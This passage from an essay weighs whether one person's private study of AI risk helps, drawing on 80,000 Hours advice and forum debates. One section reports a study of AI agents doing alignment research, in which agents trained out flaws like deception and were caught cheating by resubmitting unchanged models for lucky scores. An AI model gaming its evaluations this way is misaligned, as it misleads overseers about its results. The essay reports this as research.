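This objection is clearly right about someone who could be doing useful safety work. According to 80,000 Hours, only a few thousand people work on these risks full time, so the field loses a lot when an engineer turns down a job testing AI models to practise forecasting for a year. Most people, though, would take the time from something else. If Ruth gave up forecasting, she would probably watch more television rather than do safety work.

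Ruth doubts that a safety organisation would hire her, but she may be more useful than she thinks. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd said that 80,000 Hours had asked organisations it considers impactful which staff they most lacked. Many named operations, which covers management, hiring and accounting. Ruth does accounts for a living. She could find out whether a safety organisation would hire her by sending a few applications, which would take less time than a month of study.

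If they all turned her down, she could still work overtime and give away the £6,000 a year it would earn her. Todd's example of a place to give was METR, which had about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate, finishing them would take between four and eight years. Money would help only if METR could find people to hire.

This version of the objection applies to every hour Ruth spends on herself, including time watching television. It counts against study in particular only if study replaces the donation or the job application, which could happen. Todd says he feels less stressed when he is doing his part, and Ruth might get the same relief from reading alignment papers and then do nothing else about the risk.

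### A week or two years

In *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, Ben Norman recommends spending a week on precautions, which is about 2% of a working year. In that time, someone can buy a reusable respirator for £20–£40 and learn to check its seal, set up a password manager, and store a week or two of food and medicine. Norman also recommends that families agree never to send money in response to an urgent message without confirming it another way. Ruth's 300 hours a year come to eight working weeks.

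Critch wants some people to take six months to two years off work to study, which is 26 to 104 times as long as Norman's week. The difference in length overstates their disagreement, because they are talking about different activities. Norman limits what people do to protect themselves so that they can return to prevention. Critch wants people to study because he needs more colleagues who understand the field, and the benefit to the student is secondary. Neither recommends what Ruth does, which takes far longer than Norman's precautions and is much less intensive than Critch's training.

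When Arnold copied Critch's advice to the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic there objected that it would favour people who can save enough to live on, are already strongly motivated by the danger, and can work alone for a long time. That could exclude talented people who would have to give up too much to build the savings, who get depressed thinking about extinction by themselves, or who care about the research problems before they care about the risk. The critic also thought that studying alone, which is not how physicists train, was a poor way to learn because researchers hadn't written down many of the field's important ideas.

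The critic also complained about fairness. Moral hazard is when one person takes a risk and someone else bears the loss if it goes wrong. Here, the student takes the risk, by spending savings and leaving a career, and mostly other people benefit if it works. The critic thought the community could easily reduce this risk and ought at least to mention it, but warned at the start of the comment that it was more argumentative than their real opinion.

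Arnold replied that the advice was for some people and wasn't a plan for growing the whole field, which should also have mentors and training programmes. The time off was for learning about the problem, and people could then join an organisation, take a management job or start a project. He agreed that learning alone probably wasn't the best way. But he said mentors were scarce, so the field had to rely on people who could work things out for themselves, which he called a filter "of necessity".

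That seems a fair defence of the advice in 2018, but it is weaker now that Todd can point beginners to a structured course and a growing number of fellowships. The complaint about risk still applies. Critch would answer that people who pay for their own study benefit from it whatever happens, but the evidence that study improves anyone's large decisions is too weak to justify spending three years of savings.

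### From reading to helping

Ruth's study and safety work overlap more at the beginning than later. For people over about 25 with some work experience, 80,000 Hours usually recommends spending 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and talking to people in the field, then applying. Ruth's alignment evenings alone take about 100 hours a year. After one year, she would have done as much reading as many applicants, but she would not have talked to people in the field or applied.

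Arnold's history is an example of private study leading to useful work. In *Taking AI Risk Seriously*, he wrote that it took him five years to become someone who could seriously consider the problem. During the first couple of years, it was very important that he could think about it without pressure or obligation. He had also believed for ten years that he wasn't a technical person before he started learning calculus and found that he enjoyed it. He might have stopped reading if someone had told him in his first month that he should spend all his time on safety work.

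It is harder to say how often this happens. Two surveys, in 2020 and 2023, asked a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. Such surveys can show which courses or friends mattered to people who entered the field, but they leave out everyone who read the same things and did not enter it. To estimate the share of learners who contribute, researchers would have to follow a group of people from the time they start reading.

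The effect of private study on safety work depends on how many people it brings into the field and how many it delays. Suppose 100 people each study for 300 hours, and one of them enters safety work because of it and stays for five years. At 1,700 hours a year, the field gains 8,500 hours. The other 99 take no time from it if they would otherwise have watched television. But suppose five of the 100 were going to enter the field anyway, and each now spends an extra year reading first. The field loses 8,500 hours, which cancels the gain. Private study therefore does the most harm among the people best placed to help, because there is always more they could read before applying.

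80,000 Hours recommends spending a year on preparation if it makes a person 30% more productive. It expects unusually good opportunities to last between 4 and 15 years. The table shows the total work a person would do, measured in years at their original productivity, assuming that the first year of study makes them 30% more productive and a second adds another ten percentage points.

| Years of opportunity left | No extra study | One year of study | Two years of study |
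|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 15 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |

One year of study is worth the time it takes if more than about four years and four months remain before AGI. A second year does more harm than good unless more than 15 years remain. 80,000 Hours also suggests that people over 30 should mostly use the skills they already have, which for Ruth means accountancy.

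Todd's 2026 advice is to move even faster. He suggests asking people at an organisation what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role, then producing some work to show them. Someone who does this finds out within months whether more study would help, while Ruth could read for ten years without learning whether she was any closer to being useful.

A private learner can also use up other people's time. If a researcher spends 50 hours mentoring someone with a 10% chance of contributing 1,000 hours, the field gains 100 hours on average, twice what it spent. If the learner never intends to contribute, the field loses those 50 hours. Ruth takes nothing from the field by reading on her own, but she shouldn't accept a fellowship place or an hour of a researcher's time each week unless she is seriously considering a job in the field.

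### When AI does the research

AI may have taken over safety work by the time people now training for it are ready. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a test of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 at one kind of alignment research. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a flaw such as deception or flattery out of a small AI model, and wrote up the method. After another AI had checked the code for cheating, the agent trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent could keep trying for up to 48 hours. Five agents worked on each flaw and could read one another's results.

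Training was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests for each flaw using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore had to improve the model on every test to score above zero.

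For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten flaws. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. The agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

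The comparison favors the agents in several ways. Each researcher submitted a method without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per flaw and were judged on the best one, whose result will partly have been luck. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers 20%, but the researchers' figure is the average of six proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues note that their volunteer researchers may not have been the strongest in the field.

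The larger limit is that the study covered only flaws that already had public tests. Some dangerous behaviour may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test, and an agent can't improve a score that nobody has worked out how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and they expect that more determined cheating would be harder to catch.

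Even with these limits, the result is bad news for someone planning to spend three years learning to invent fixes for well-understood flaws. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training examples for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of that model's safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Todd told Qureshi that people may be running out of time to influence the technology, though he doesn't think everyone has to plan for the shortest timeline. A senior official can do much more in the next two years than a new graduate can.

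Automation could also temporarily increase the demand for people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that they had many more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. If agents test hundreds of methods a week, somebody has to decide which flaws matter, write the tests and check for cheating. Running the agents also requires computers, grants and contracts, so the organisations doing it will need accountants until AI can do their work too.

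Ruth's third evening was never likely to lead to a research career, and this makes that even less likely, but it might improve her chances of contributing in a smaller way. If an assistant misleads her about housing association accounts in a way she hasn't seen described, she could save the conversation and send it to the developer. Chen and colleagues want a tool that could turn a few examples of a new failure into a proper test, and an accountant may recognise a wrong answer about accounts that an AI researcher would miss.

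### Emergencies and ordinary life

The objection so far rests on judging every other use of time against safety work. Some people in the field think this is a mistake even for those who do safety work. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, AnnaSalamon (2022) replied to people who had put parts of their lives on hold because of AI. She accepted that AI might well kill everyone, but she thought the right response depended on how long the emergency would last and how well anyone knew what to do about it.

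AnnaSalamon thought people working on AI risk would do better to stay healthy, rested and able to learn, because the worst danger might be two years away or more than thirty, and nobody had a reliable account of which work would help. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year will get more done by going to bed. Similarly, a woman who knows she will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage may sensibly take a mind-numbing job with long hours, but if she didn't know what would save the house, she would do better to protect her health and her ability to learn.

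She therefore wanted people to build abilities useful in many situations. The list in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* includes calibration, honesty, scientific knowledge, practice at finishing projects and the ability to form deep friendships. Ruth could take some of this as support for her forecasting.

The commenter steven0461 objected that if people in the field don't have serious hobbies, they presumably think hobbies aren't worth the time. To change their minds, someone would have to explain how an hour of Egyptology or motorcycle repair helps more than an hour of thinking about AI risk. The same objection applies to Ruth. "General ability" could justify almost any pastime, so if she wants to count her forecasting as a public service, she should be able to explain step by step how it helps somebody.

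Buck, another commenter, defended working to exhaustion, though he said he was very unconfident about it. He thought some people were good enough for a safety job only if they worked obsessively for 60 hours a week. Someone who did that for 50 weeks before giving up for good would contribute 3,000 hours. At 35 hours a week they would contribute none, because nobody would hire them. Early hours are also worth more if many more people will want to do the work later.

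AnnaSalamon answered that this would make sense if only one engineering project mattered and it would end within a year or two. In practice, someone who isn't hired for one project can do something useful elsewhere, and an experienced person who is still alert after several years is hard to replace. She had no objection to trying a 60-hour week. Her reply is persuasive for a field that is still unsure what to do, but Buck's argument gets stronger as less time remains.

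Her main evidence about private life was her own experience. Around 2016, she badly wanted a child but decided to wait because she expected AGI soon and thought she could help with safety. She examined her feelings with every technique she knew, and most of the people she consulted thought the decision was sound, both then and a few years later. But she ended up in "a sort of bleached out depression", which was hard for her to notice directly. She struggled to care about anything, and it became easier to go through the motions of trying than to mean it. One person's account can't show how common this is, but it does suggest that giving up something important for safety work can damage the work as well.

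Rob Bensinger liked the post but objected to treating AI and daily life as separate subjects. He argued that parents who want to send their children to college should save for it, and should also try to stop AI from killing them first. Another commenter replied that this ignored how much each effort achieves. An extra $200,000 might noticeably improve one child's education, but almost nobody could use it to noticeably lower the risk from AI. Parents who do safety work therefore need some reason besides the benefit to their own children, just as Ruth would need one besides her 26 minutes of extra life.

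People can also misjudge how important safety work is compared with other work. In *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a forum writer describes a researcher who had become fairly sure that developers would solve alignment without any special effort. People asked him whether he should keep working on it anyway, given the remaining 1% chance that they wouldn't. The writer accepts that 1% of an enormous loss is still enormous, but argues that the researcher's top priority had arguably become 100 times less important, and that he might now do more good by working on how governments use AI or how to keep it secure. A commenter replied that the researcher's confidence was a minority view and that nobody really knew how hard alignment would be. The writer and the commenter can both be right, but there is reason to distrust any argument whose conclusion stays the same whatever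 the odds.

### Being seen to prepare

Another defence of private preparation is that it helps persuade other people. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* reports that its writer's friends didn't take warnings about AGI seriously, often because they thought someone who believed the warnings would live differently. It argues that learning to survive without electricity or shops would improve the writer's own chances and also be an honest signal, one that would be too much trouble to fake.

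The same writer worried that preparing could backfire by making people who fear AI look like conspiracy theorists. That worry is reasonable, given the looks Sharon Korinek got for not saving for college. A commenter on the post questioned whether the preparation would work. They expected AGI to be either not that dangerous or deadly no matter what anyone had stored, and thought a slower collapse would leave time to prepare later.

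Ruth's studying is a poor signal because nobody sees it. Her sister might take her more seriously if Ruth turned down a well-paid job speeding up AI, or if she published forecasts about AI that came true. The forecasts would be better evidence, since people can give up a great deal for a wrong belief.

### A test for an hour of study

Ruth can justify her study in two ways, and she can easily switch between them. When an evening of study does little for her own future, she can tell herself that the world needs more informed people, and when it does nothing for the world, she can say that she is entitled to look after herself. To stop herself doing this, she could ask whether she would still choose each activity if only the benefit to other people counted, and whether she would choose it if only the benefit to herself did.

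| Activity | For others alone | For herself alone |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for a finance job at a safety organisation | Yes | Only if she would like the job |
| Scoring two AI advisers and posting the results | Probably | Yes |
| The first hour of forecasting training | No | Yes |
| Her hundredth evening of forecasting | No | Only if she enjoys it |
| A tenth paper on a flaw she already understands | Only if she is about to apply | Only if she enjoys it |

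The test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit reasoning because it judges each benefit separately. If an hour is worth 6 to Ruth and 6 to other people, and she gives up something worth 10 to spend it, the hour is worthwhile even though neither benefit would justify it alone. But she made up both sixes, and her wish to keep her hobby could have inflated them. When an activity fails both questions, she should be able to say who gains from it, and roughly how much, before she spends another evening on it.
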